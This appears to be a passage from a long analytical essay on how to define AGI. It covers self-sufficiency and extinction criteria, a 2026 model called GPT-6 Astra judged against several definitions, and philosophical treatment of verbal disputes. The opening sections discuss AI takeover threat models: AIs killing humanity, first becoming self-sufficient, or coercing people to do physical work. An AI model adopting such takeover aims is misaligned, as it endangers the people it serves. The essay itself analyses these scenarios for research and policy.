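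The argument that varied obstacles require broad competence is much stronger for surviving without people than for killing them. Surprise might help AIs kill people, but it would not help them prevent corrosion. No single advantage would let them both repair a broken turbine and replace an exhausted mine, and they would face such problems for as long as they existed. The ability to do without people is therefore better evidence of generality than the ability to kill them.

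A system could sustain itself without being generally intelligent, however. Bacteria have maintained and copied themselves for billions of years without being intelligent. Small machines that reproduced in the same way might also last indefinitely, although a civilisation that depends on chip factories could hardly sustain itself without intelligence. Cotra's definition also concerns a whole population of systems. Thousands of specialised systems might together keep an industrial economy running even if none of them was general, much as OpenAI's definition of AGI could cover a collection of narrow programs.

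AGI could exist without being self-sufficient. An AI might know how to run every part of its supply chain but have too few robots to do it, and so still need people to build and repair the power stations. Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on how widely companies use AI as well as on what AI can do. She sees this as an advantage, since she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. At the start of 2026, she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

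Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. This is a good reason to watch for self-sufficiency in systems that try to preserve themselves. But a system that pursues some goal without trying to preserve itself, or one that makes a catastrophic mistake, could end humanity and then stop working.

AIs could also take over the world without being self-sufficient. They might persuade or force people to do the physical work for them, which would give them a reason to keep those people alive. AIs may not need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction either.

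Killing the last people could be harder than killing most of them, for the reasons the tournament's forecasters gave. An AI might ignore people in remote places because they didn't threaten it. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that these people would still face the side effects of what the AI did next. A superintelligence in full control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, with results that the survivors might not live through. Extinction would then be a by-product of the AI's growth without people. Killing most of humanity may well be easier than outlasting it, but it is less clear that killing everyone would be.

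For some purposes it matters a great deal whether anything outlasts humanity. niplav wanted to know whether AI would cause extinction and whether the AI would then die out too. Another commenter suggested that this could separate "successionists", who are willing to see AI inherit the world, from pessimists about AI who would also value a good future without humans. If the AI died out too, there would be no successor to value. The criterion does not distinguish these outcomes, because software meets it as soon as it can kill everyone.

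### The cost of defining AGI by danger

niplav used danger only as a sufficient condition, but others have put it into the definition. One writer has defined AGI as AI capable enough to be "a genuine threat to humanity's future or survival" if people misuse it or it has the wrong goals. A critic called this vague and subjective. It also makes the claim that AGI could threaten humanity true by definition, so no evidence could count for or against it. And because the definition includes misuse, it covers a narrow tool that is dangerous only in the hands of a skilled person.

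Even a partial link between AGI and extinction can distort a forecast. Consider an example with invented numbers and 100 equally likely futures. In 40, somebody builds AGI, defined by its abilities, and 4 of those 40 end in extinction caused by the AGI. In another 5, narrower software causes extinction and nobody has built AGI. The other 55 have neither AGI nor extinction. A forecaster might then change the definition so that any AI that causes extinction counts as AGI.

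| | AGI defined by abilities | AI that causes extinction also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with AGI | 40 | 45 |
| Extinctions in those futures | 4 | 9 |
| Chance of extinction with AGI | 10% | 20% |
| Futures without AGI | 60 | 55 |
| Extinctions in those futures | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of extinction without AGI | About 8% | 0% |
| Extinctions in all 100 futures | 9 | 9 |

The second forecast counts any system able to end humanity as AGI, which doubles the danger attributed to AGI although nothing in the world has changed. Narrower software now appears to pose no risk of extinction, because every case in which it killed everyone is counted as AGI. A reader of this forecast might conclude that governments should worry only about AGI, even though software that was narrower than AGI under the original definition caused more than half of the extinctions.

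niplav's criterion has a less predictable effect, because it covers software that could cause extinction as well as software that does. Suppose that in 15 of the 55 peaceful futures somebody builds narrower software with this ability, but nobody is harmed. These futures would now count as AGI futures too. There would be 60 of them with 9 extinctions, which is 15%. With 50 such futures instead of 15, the figure would be 9 in 95, or about 9.5%, which is slightly lower than under the original definition. The criterion can therefore make AGI look more or less dangerous, depending on how often people build dangerous software that never does its worst.

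The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, defined AGI for a 2022 prize competition about AI forecasts. Its definition described a world in which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, but also accepted AI systems that transformed the world to a comparable degree, economically or otherwise. Actual human extinction, or a drastic limit on humanity's future potential, "automatically counts for the purposes of this definition".

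The fund had a sensible reason for this rule. A catastrophe would not show up as rapid economic growth, so a purely economic test could fail to recognize an AGI that killed everyone before growth rose. But the rule was broader than necessary. A commenter asked about a person who used AI to create a deadly synthetic virus that they could not have made without it. The commenter argued that this would be the work of a human and a narrow AI, yet under the wording it seemed to count as the arrival of AGI.

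Someone replying for the fund said that it would not count, and that the definition had not expressed this perfectly. An AI probably would count if it formed the intention itself and then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet produce as much as a fully automated economy. The commenter was satisfied. Under this interpretation, extinction is no longer enough to establish that AGI has arrived, because it also matters whether the AI or humans did the planning.

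The fund could have avoided the absurd verdict without mentioning extinction by asking whether the AI was able to replace human labour, even if it never did. An AI with that ability would be AGI even if it killed everyone before the economy had time to grow. Forecasters could then separately estimate the chance of extinction from any kind of AI. In the invented example, that chance is 9%, whichever systems people call AGI.

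## One model judged by several definitions, and the case for dropping the word

OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train the model, had both said that AGI was here. The argument that followed makes Astra a good test of whether the definitions of AGI give different answers when applied to a real model.

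### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was the more cautious of the two. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thought it had come gradually. He was most impressed that Astra can use a computer as a person does, which lets it work in programs that have no special connection for AI.

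In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that people have their own definitions. He thought the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to what they need. He considered it a detail whether it does this by changing its internal settings or by writing notes to itself. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

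Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote "AGI has arrived" on September 6. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply it with many more chips. This financial interest is a good reason to check Huang's claim, but it does not make the claim false.

It was also his second such announcement of the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, Fortune (2026) reported. If AGI in Fridman's sense already existed in March, Astra cannot have brought it in September, so Huang either meant something else the second time or was announcing something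 that had already happened.

AGI Society found no definition in either man's September statement, but The Next Web says Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase does not specify which humans, which tasks or how much smarter, so nobody could use it to check whether he was right.

### How others answered

Gary Marcus, the critic of language models who helped Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He was kinder about the model itself. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, quotes his first impressions that Astra looked impressive and might be a genuine advance. Marcus was also pleased that Astra built explicit symbolic models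 of the games it played, because he had argued for years that AI needed such models.

Marcus's own standard is a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. Before Astra appeared, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued more generally, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that claims of AGI confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

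AGI Society replied by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of them. OpenAI's own results were very uneven, with Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

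AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Combining the achievements of all of a company's models makes it seem to have built a more general system than it has. For example, a few days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but said that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it.

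Forrester was one of the few outside observers to agree that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and predicted that AGI would come in stages. It now judges that Astra has reached the lowest stage, "competent" AGI. Forrester deserves some credit for writing down its criteria in advance. But a system at this stage only needs to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which sounds more like narrow AI than general AI.

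### Two scores on one test

The strongest evidence in Astra's favour came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ because ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses.

A harness is the software around a model. In these games it shows the model each new position, passes on its moves, and controls which tools and memory the model has. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so after a few hundred moves its only information about the early ones is what the harness sends back to it.

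ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes and reread them later, but it has to decide what to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
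|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning switched off and the Provider Adapter on, it scored 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the run that scored 62.7% ($18,817 against $26,098).

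OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, about five weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

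Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own coverage did the same. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still eight times as high.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it tests them under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who do not forget their plans after every move. People who could remember a game only through their own notes would probably do worse too. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

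Astra compares well with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is harder to beat than the average person. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so even 62.7% may match or exceed the ordinary human level, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

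A harness can also give a model tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The harness let the model write and run programs, and it wrote 734 of them for 25 games. Strands Agents offers no independent proof of this result, which probably comes from the public games, so it is not comparable with Astra's official scores. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it gave Astra such tools. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes this performance to the model and its tools together.

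Hendrycks and colleagues would not give a model credit for workarounds that hide a poor memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system that people use. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice between these policies can change a score by 37 points.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on the basis of either score. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect result would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

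### Verdicts on Astra

No one seems to have published a score for Astra on the ten human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, but it would be surprising if it got the 100% they require. GPT-5 lost points because it made things up, and Astra still does. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. (OpenAI's own test put the rate at 4.2%, so the choice of test matters a lot.) According to Forrester, Astra loses whatever it learns during a session when the session ends, so it may share GPT-5's other major weakness, the inability to store new memories.

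The evidence on paid work is more direct. Astra scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, far short of "most". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also reports that the launch results did not include one of OpenAI's own tests of economically valuable work.

| What AGI means | Is Astra AGI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities: "Emerging", the lowest level of Google DeepMind's grid | Yes | Much weaker chatbots already qualified in 2023 |
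| Abilities: "Competent", the next level | Not measured | Nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks |
| Abilities: all ten at the level of a well-educated adult | Not measured, but probably not | It makes things up and does not keep what it learns |
| Paid work: outperforms humans at most of it | Apparently not | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Learning: any human skill, as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Fewer moves than people on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but only in grid games |
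| Danger: could cause human extinction against resistance | Not measured | OpenAI rates it "Critical" in cybersecurity, a much lower bar |

The definitions disagree about Astra, which passes the easiest and apparently fails the one in OpenAI's charter. But half of the verdicts are "not measured", and better testing might turn several of them into a no. Some of the disagreement about Astra in September therefore came from missing evidence rather than from the meaning of "AGI".

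People with the same evidence disagree about whether current systems are AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities, because predicting text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. By his definition, Astra is certainly AGI, but so were its predecessors, so Brockman was wrong to suggest that it might be the first. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that no current system qualifies. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would read less than people do and learn better, whereas today's models have to consume the entire internet.

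Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, has been using Astra. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If AGI is defined by the ability to do paid work, doing the same job faster might be enough.

### A vague word seen from close up

Toner thinks disputes like this one are a reason to retire the term. She compares AGI to a cloud, a spread of related ideas with no sharp edge, which works as a landmark from a distance. When every existing system could do only one thing, the term gave people roughly the right direction, whichever part of the cloud they had in mind. Today's AI is inside the cloud because it meets some definitions and falls short of others, so the term no longer gives a clear direction.

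She gives the example of three people discussing AGI who believe they mean the same thing by it. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with some tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, including consciousness. If they argue about whether AGI is safe or when it will come, they will misunderstand each other from the start.

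Toner recommends different replacements for different purposes. People often say AGI when they expect a particular change to transform the world, and she would have them name that change. For example, AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive and permanent job losses, while AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips could dispense with people. Others say AGI only to indicate that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests they say that, or use "superintelligence", which she considers equally vague but still far enough away to be useful.

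One of her readers doubted the last suggestion because they had already begun to see misleading definitions of superintelligence. The reader blamed people who benefit from claiming to have reached an impressive goal and who change the definition until they can. If that is the cause, a new word will keep its meaning only until someone can profit from claiming to have achieved it. Toner's specific milestones should hold up better, because it is harder to pretend that power stations run without people than that a program is "general".

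### Whether AGI can be defined at all

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who wrote the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, believes that nobody can define AGI in a useful way (*Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, 2025).

His most defensible version of AGI is a system that could do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks, given only a simple instruction or a single example, and match an average professional on quality, speed and cost. He rejects even this version because paid work changes as machines take it over.

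He says that fixing the list at the tasks of January 2025 gives a viable definition of something, but he expected such a famous term to describe a more lasting idea. The alternative is to also require the system to do every task that becomes important in the future. Nobody could test that without waiting decades to see what work people end up doing.

Togelius's argument shows that a definition of AGI based on paid work has to be either temporary or untestable, but it does not quite prove that AGI is undefinable. He produces a workable definition and dislikes it because it would go out of date. The poverty line and the basket of goods used to measure inflation also go out of date, but statisticians revise them from time to time and people go on using them.

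His practical complaints are stronger. He calls the term lazy because it lets people avoid specifying which abilities they mean and what those abilities would affect. He calls it misleading partly because it suggests that a single event divides history into before and after AGI. Anyone who believes in such an event should argue for it openly instead of letting the word imply it. He asks writers to replace AGI with a more precise term each time they use it, and warns that this may change the argument, often by narrowing it. For example, "Astra can operate most office software" is a narrower claim than Brockman's "we are in the AGI era", and one that anyone can check.

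Togelius notes that Shane Legg, who suggested the name, also accepts that AGI is hard to define and may be better understood as a spectrum. Legg keeps the word anyway, and the two disagree about whether a vague aim is worth having.

### AGI as a goal for research and policy

Part of the case for dropping the word "AGI" is an objection to AGI as a research goal. The 2025 paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six traps a field can fall into if it gives AGI too much weight. One of its co-authors, writing in Tech Policy Press, calls AGI a thought exercise that distracts researchers and policymakers from better-defined goals they could reach sooner. The same article cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of the experts preferred to prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over "the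 direct pursuit of AGI". The poll is evidence about priorities, since an expert could give that answer and still think AGI is a perfectly clear idea.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* by Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that the construct misleads governance, and its subtitle calls AGI an "illusion". A law that took effect once a company built AGI would be hard to enforce, because the regulator would first have to prove that the company had built it, and the company could choose from a dozen definitions in its defence. OpenAI and Microsoft had this trouble in a private contract and eventually replaced AGI with dates and sums of money.

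That difficulty is a good reason to keep the word "AGI" out of statutes, but a weaker reason to call AGI an illusion. Legislators avoid the term "dangerous driving" where they can set a speed limit instead, yet dangerous driving is real. A loose word is also better than none if officials have to prepare for systems that nobody can yet describe exactly.

### The drive to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has answered this kind of criticism by comparing progress toward AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination becomes more ambiguous as the driver gets closer, but that does not show it was never real.

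Someone driving from New York to the Bay Area can travel for days without deciding between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Near the end they need an address, and passengers who agreed about the route may disagree about whether they have arrived. It would be odd to conclude from this that the Bay Area doesn't exist, or that the directions were useless earlier in the trip.

The comparison is a good answer to Togelius, who infers from the lack of a precise definition that the concept was never much use. It does little to answer Toner, who accepts that AGI was a helpful landmark from far away but now wants something more precise. It also partly explains Brockman's "AGI era", which is like saying that we have entered a region without saying where in it we are.

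But the towns of the Bay Area are close together, so a driver who reaches one has nearly reached the others, while the milestones that people call AGI may be far apart. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first large language models, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a much stricter version in 2050. If those dates are right, "nearly at AGI" could describe any year in about three decades. If AI instead passes all the milestones within a few years, the word will have been a reasonable name for the whole period, and few people will care which milestone came first.

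## Whether disputes over the definition are only about words

People will keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived until AI has passed every milestone that people call AGI. Some of these disagreements are about what AI can do or will do. Others are verbal disputes, in which people agree about what AI can and will do but use the word "AGI" in different senses.

A well-known example of a verbal dispute comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel moves so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, because the squirrel always faces him. Everyone agrees where the man and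 the squirrel were at each moment, so distinguishing the two senses settles the dispute.

### What makes a dispute verbal

The philosopher David Chalmers starts from this story in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He proposes that a dispute over a sentence is verbal when people disagree about the sentence wholly because they disagree about what a word in it means. If that is only part of the reason, the dispute is partly verbal. Chalmers offers this definition as an approximation and relies on examples just as much.

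By this definition, a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI is already here, is impressed by the range of things language models can do. Joscha Bach, who thinks it isn't, objects to how much training text they need to do them. Each could accept the other's observation, so their dispute may be mostly about the word "AGI". Two people who accept the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues might also disagree about whether any current system is AGI, but their dispute would be about test scores, and they could settle it by running the tests.

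People can have a verbal dispute even when they mean the same thing by a word. Suppose two journalists both use "AGI" to mean whatever AI researchers mean by it. One thinks researchers mean a machine that can do most jobs, and the other thinks they mean a machine as versatile as an average adult. The journalists might then agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do but disagree about whether it is AGI. At least one of them would be wrong about what researchers mean, though both could be right about what Astra can do. Chalmers counts such disputes as verbal, but some other definitions of "verbal dispute" exclude them.

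Some verbal disputes matter a great deal. Courts must decide what "murder" covers, and money can depend on one word in a contract, as it did for OpenAI and Microsoft. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also have strong associations, so a community may regard an act differently once it accepts that the word applies. Where nothing like this is at stake, Chalmers calls the dispute merely verbal and advises people to move on. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, likewise writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over.

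Calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to telling people that they have been arguing about nothing, so the claim needs evidence. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* describes a "heavy burden of proof" when the dispute is between philosophers, who usually choose their words with care. The burden is probably lighter for disputes about AGI, because prominent people often use the term without defining it.

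### Barring the word

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute, which he calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a disagreement that people can state without the word and that was part of the original dispute. Roughly, it was part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original sentence too.
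3. If there is such a disagreement, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and people can argue about what remains. If there is none, the dispute was about the word.

Two people who disagree about whether someone is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet would find it much harder to name a disagreement that remains without the word, because they all accept the same measurements.

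For disputes about what something is, Chalmers recommends using subscripts to give each proposed definition its own term. If one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, they can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may still disagree about which kind moral responsibility requires. But if they agree on everything about both kinds, they were only arguing about which kind to call "freedom".

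The same can be done for AGI. Let AGI-1 be a system that outperforms people at most paid work, and AGI-2 a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human can. People who disagree about which of these is AGI can then ask whether a system could be AGI-1 without being AGI-2, which is a question about AI and the economy. The answer depends partly on how much paid work consists of learning things nobody could have prepared for.

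The AI safety community calls this tabooing a word, after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularized the advice there. His example in *Taboo Your Words* is the old question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If one person has to say "acoustic vibrations" instead of "sound" and the other "auditory experiences", they no longer contradict each other.

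Yudkowsky also applied the method to "artificial intelligence". He guessed that if someone asked a group of futurists whether we would have it in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate themselves on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might find they expected very different things. So barring a word can reveal a hidden disagreement, as well as show that an apparent one isn't real. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who both announced AGI in September 2026, may likewise agree only on the word.

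He is stricter than Chalmers in one respect, because he warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, and "AGI-1" is a new word. His version is safer in conversation, where people soon forget which number meant what, but subscripts are more convenient in a long written argument that mentions both ideas many times.

Chalmers allows for an exception to his test, because some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express what is at issue. Two people might agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is right, and he does not think this makes their dispute verbal. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare. By contrast, if two people agreed on everything else about an object but disagreed about whether it was a car, they would plainly be arguing about the word.

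Under most definitions, "AGI" is more like "car" than like "right". If two people agreed on everything a system could do, how it worked and what it would do next, but disagreed about whether it was AGI, they would probably be disagreeing only about the word. People who require AGI to be conscious are a possible exception, because they might agree on all these things and still disagree about whether the system has experiences. Chalmers thinks that would be a real disagreement, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that no real question would be left.

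### The extinction criterion without the word AGI

The argument between niplav and Thane Ruthenis is a good case for the test because both explained what they meant. The sentence in dispute is roughly "A language model that could wipe out humanity despite resistance would be AGI." niplav accepts it and Ruthenis rejects it.

Barring the word "AGI" from the dispute also means barring close substitutes such as "real general intelligence". Subscripts can separate the two meanings. AGI-1 can be software able to cause human extinction even if humans try to prevent it, and AGI-2 can be software that runs the particular algorithm that Ruthenis believes general intelligence to be. AGI-1 covers less than niplav means by "AGI", since niplav gave only a sufficient condition, but it covers the case niplav and Ruthenis were arguing about.

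Ruthenis and niplav should both agree that the lethal model is AGI-1, since the example describes it that way. They should also agree that it is not AGI-2, because Ruthenis thinks it only approximates the algorithm and niplav doubts that such an algorithm exists. Neither thinks extinction would be less of a disaster if the model were only an approximation. Their only disagreement about the lethal model seems to be what to call it.

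Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition. One is whether general intelligence is one kind of thing, as Ruthenis thinks, or a mixture of many, as niplav suspects. Another is whether current methods will keep improving on trend until they produce a lethal system, which Ruthenis doubted. People can also disagree about whether governments and companies should act differently depending on the answers.

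The table applies Chalmers's test to each of these questions, by asking whether agreement on it would also bring agreement on the label.

| Question | If both said yes, would they agree on the label? | If both said no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is general intelligence one particular algorithm? | Perhaps not, since niplav could still go by what a system can do | Probably, since Ruthenis would lose the reason for withholding the label |
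| Will current methods keep improving until they produce a lethal system? | No | No, though the lethal model would be hypothetical |
| Should policy depend on whether the lethal system runs the algorithm? | No | No |

Only the question about the algorithm is nearly part of the original dispute. It is the reason Ruthenis withholds the label "AGI", but niplav might keep using the term for lethal software even after being persuaded that the algorithm exists. The dispute is therefore partly about words. The questions about the trend and about policy are not part of it, so people can work on them without first deciding what AGI means.

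Ruthenis did not think the label should make much difference to policy. The prediction about whether language models will stall before they become dangerous matters more. Someone who expects them to stall has less reason to limit the computing power that goes into them and more reason to watch for a new kind of algorithm. Someone who expects progress to continue has the opposite priorities. Both can defend their priorities without using the word "AGI".

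Whether general intelligence is one algorithm may need the same treatment again, since nobody has written the algorithm down. People who believe in such an algorithm can say what they expect to observe, for example that a system without it will fail badly outside its training data no matter how large the system becomes. If both sides agreed on all such predictions, it would be doubtful that they still disagreed about anything.

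### Whether the argument is itself evidence

Some people think the amount of argument about the word "AGI" is evidence that AGI is close. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* makes this case with a comparison much like Geoffrey Irving's drive to the Bay Area. Friends planning a holiday in New York agree on where they are going while they are far away, and start to argue about which part of New York they meant only when they get near.

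One person replied that people also disagree about what the second coming of Christ will look like, and that this does not make it imminent. This person used "AGI" for AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. Other people's arguments about the word are no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon.

The post's defender answered with a formula. Let P be the probability that someone gave to AGI having arrived before noticing the argument. Let V be the probability of so much argument if AGI has not arrived, divided by its probability if AGI has arrived. The new probability is then:

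1 / (1 + V × (1 − P) / P)

Someone who starts with a 30% chance that AGI has arrived, and thinks this much argument is five times as likely if it has as if it hasn't, should move to 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.3), or about 68%. If they think people would argue just as much either way, they should stay at 30%.

The formula is correct, but its result depends on V, which nobody has measured. Companies gain attention by announcing AGI and critics by denying it, so there might be plenty of argument long before AGI arrives. The defender also conceded that the evidence concerns only the average meaning of the word. Defining "AGI" as a particular event does not make that event more likely.

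### How people ought to use the word

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people who mean different things by a word may still have a genuine disagreement, because they may be disagreeing about how to use it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. People rarely say that they are doing it. They just use the word the way they favour and hope that others will follow.

Chalmers agrees that such questions are substantive, and borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for them. Perfectly rational beings might not care which word went with which idea, but for everyone else, the accepted meaning of an important word affects which ideas get attention, which questions are easy to ask and which conclusions seem natural. He thinks the argument about Pluto is best understood this way. The astronomers knew the facts and had to decide on a good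 meaning for "planet", given its place in science and in ordinary culture.

Much of the argument about AGI makes more sense if people are defining the term for different purposes. niplav said that people on LessWrong talk about AGI because it could drastically change the future, which is a reason to let the word cover any system able to end humanity. Ruthenis wanted a narrower use, to distinguish between systems that may behave differently. The forum commenter who objected to calling an average-person-level machine AGI was worried that this would mislead readers of older warnings. Researchers could check whether it would by asking people what they infer when they read that AGI has arrived.

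People can often settle a dispute over a definition by giving each meaning its own term, as astronomers did when they called Pluto a "dwarf planet". This works less well when the original term is valuable. "AGI" attracts investors, researchers and headlines that "AGI-2" would not, so people have a reason to fight over it.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean deliberately replacing a vague concept with a more useful one. "Fish" once included whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept. Physicists replaced "warm" with temperature, which they could measure. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, and fruitful, by which he mostly meant that scientists could state general laws with it. He also wanted it to be as simple as those three requirements allowed. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or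 false.

Every definition of AGI falls short of at least one of these standards. The $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on was fairly exact but had little to do with what anyone else means by AGI. The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to ordinary usage and reasonably exact, though graders may differ. Nobody has shown that a system's total score predicts much beyond the tests, so it is unknown whether they are fruitful. niplav's criterion picks out something that everyone has reason to care about, but it is inexact until someone specifies how hard humans are trying to prevent their extinction.

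Carnap's approach lets people choose different explications for different purposes. It also suggests that, instead of saying "that isn't what AGI means", critics should argue that a definition is too vague to apply, departs too far from the usual meaning, or has no useful consequences.

### Whether general intelligence is a useful category

Even when two people agree on all the facts, one of them may have the better category. Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish but admits that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael could agree with the naturalist Linnaeus on every fact about whales and still call them fish. But "mammal" is the more informative word for a biologist. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar sea animal is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk, which is much more than they could infer from knowing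 only that it has fins and lives in the sea.

"General intelligence" might be a category like "mammal". Learning that a system had it would then tell people a good deal about the system's untested abilities, and Ruthenis would be right to want a word for it. It might instead be a category like "weed", a word that gardeners need but that tells a botanist only that somebody doesn't want the plant there.

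The correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is some evidence for the first possibility in humans. The jagged capabilities of present AI systems count against it, at least for those systems. Researchers could look for a similar correlation across many AI models, but they would have to interpret it carefully, because newer models usually have more computing power and better training and might improve at most things for that reason, without having any one general faculty.

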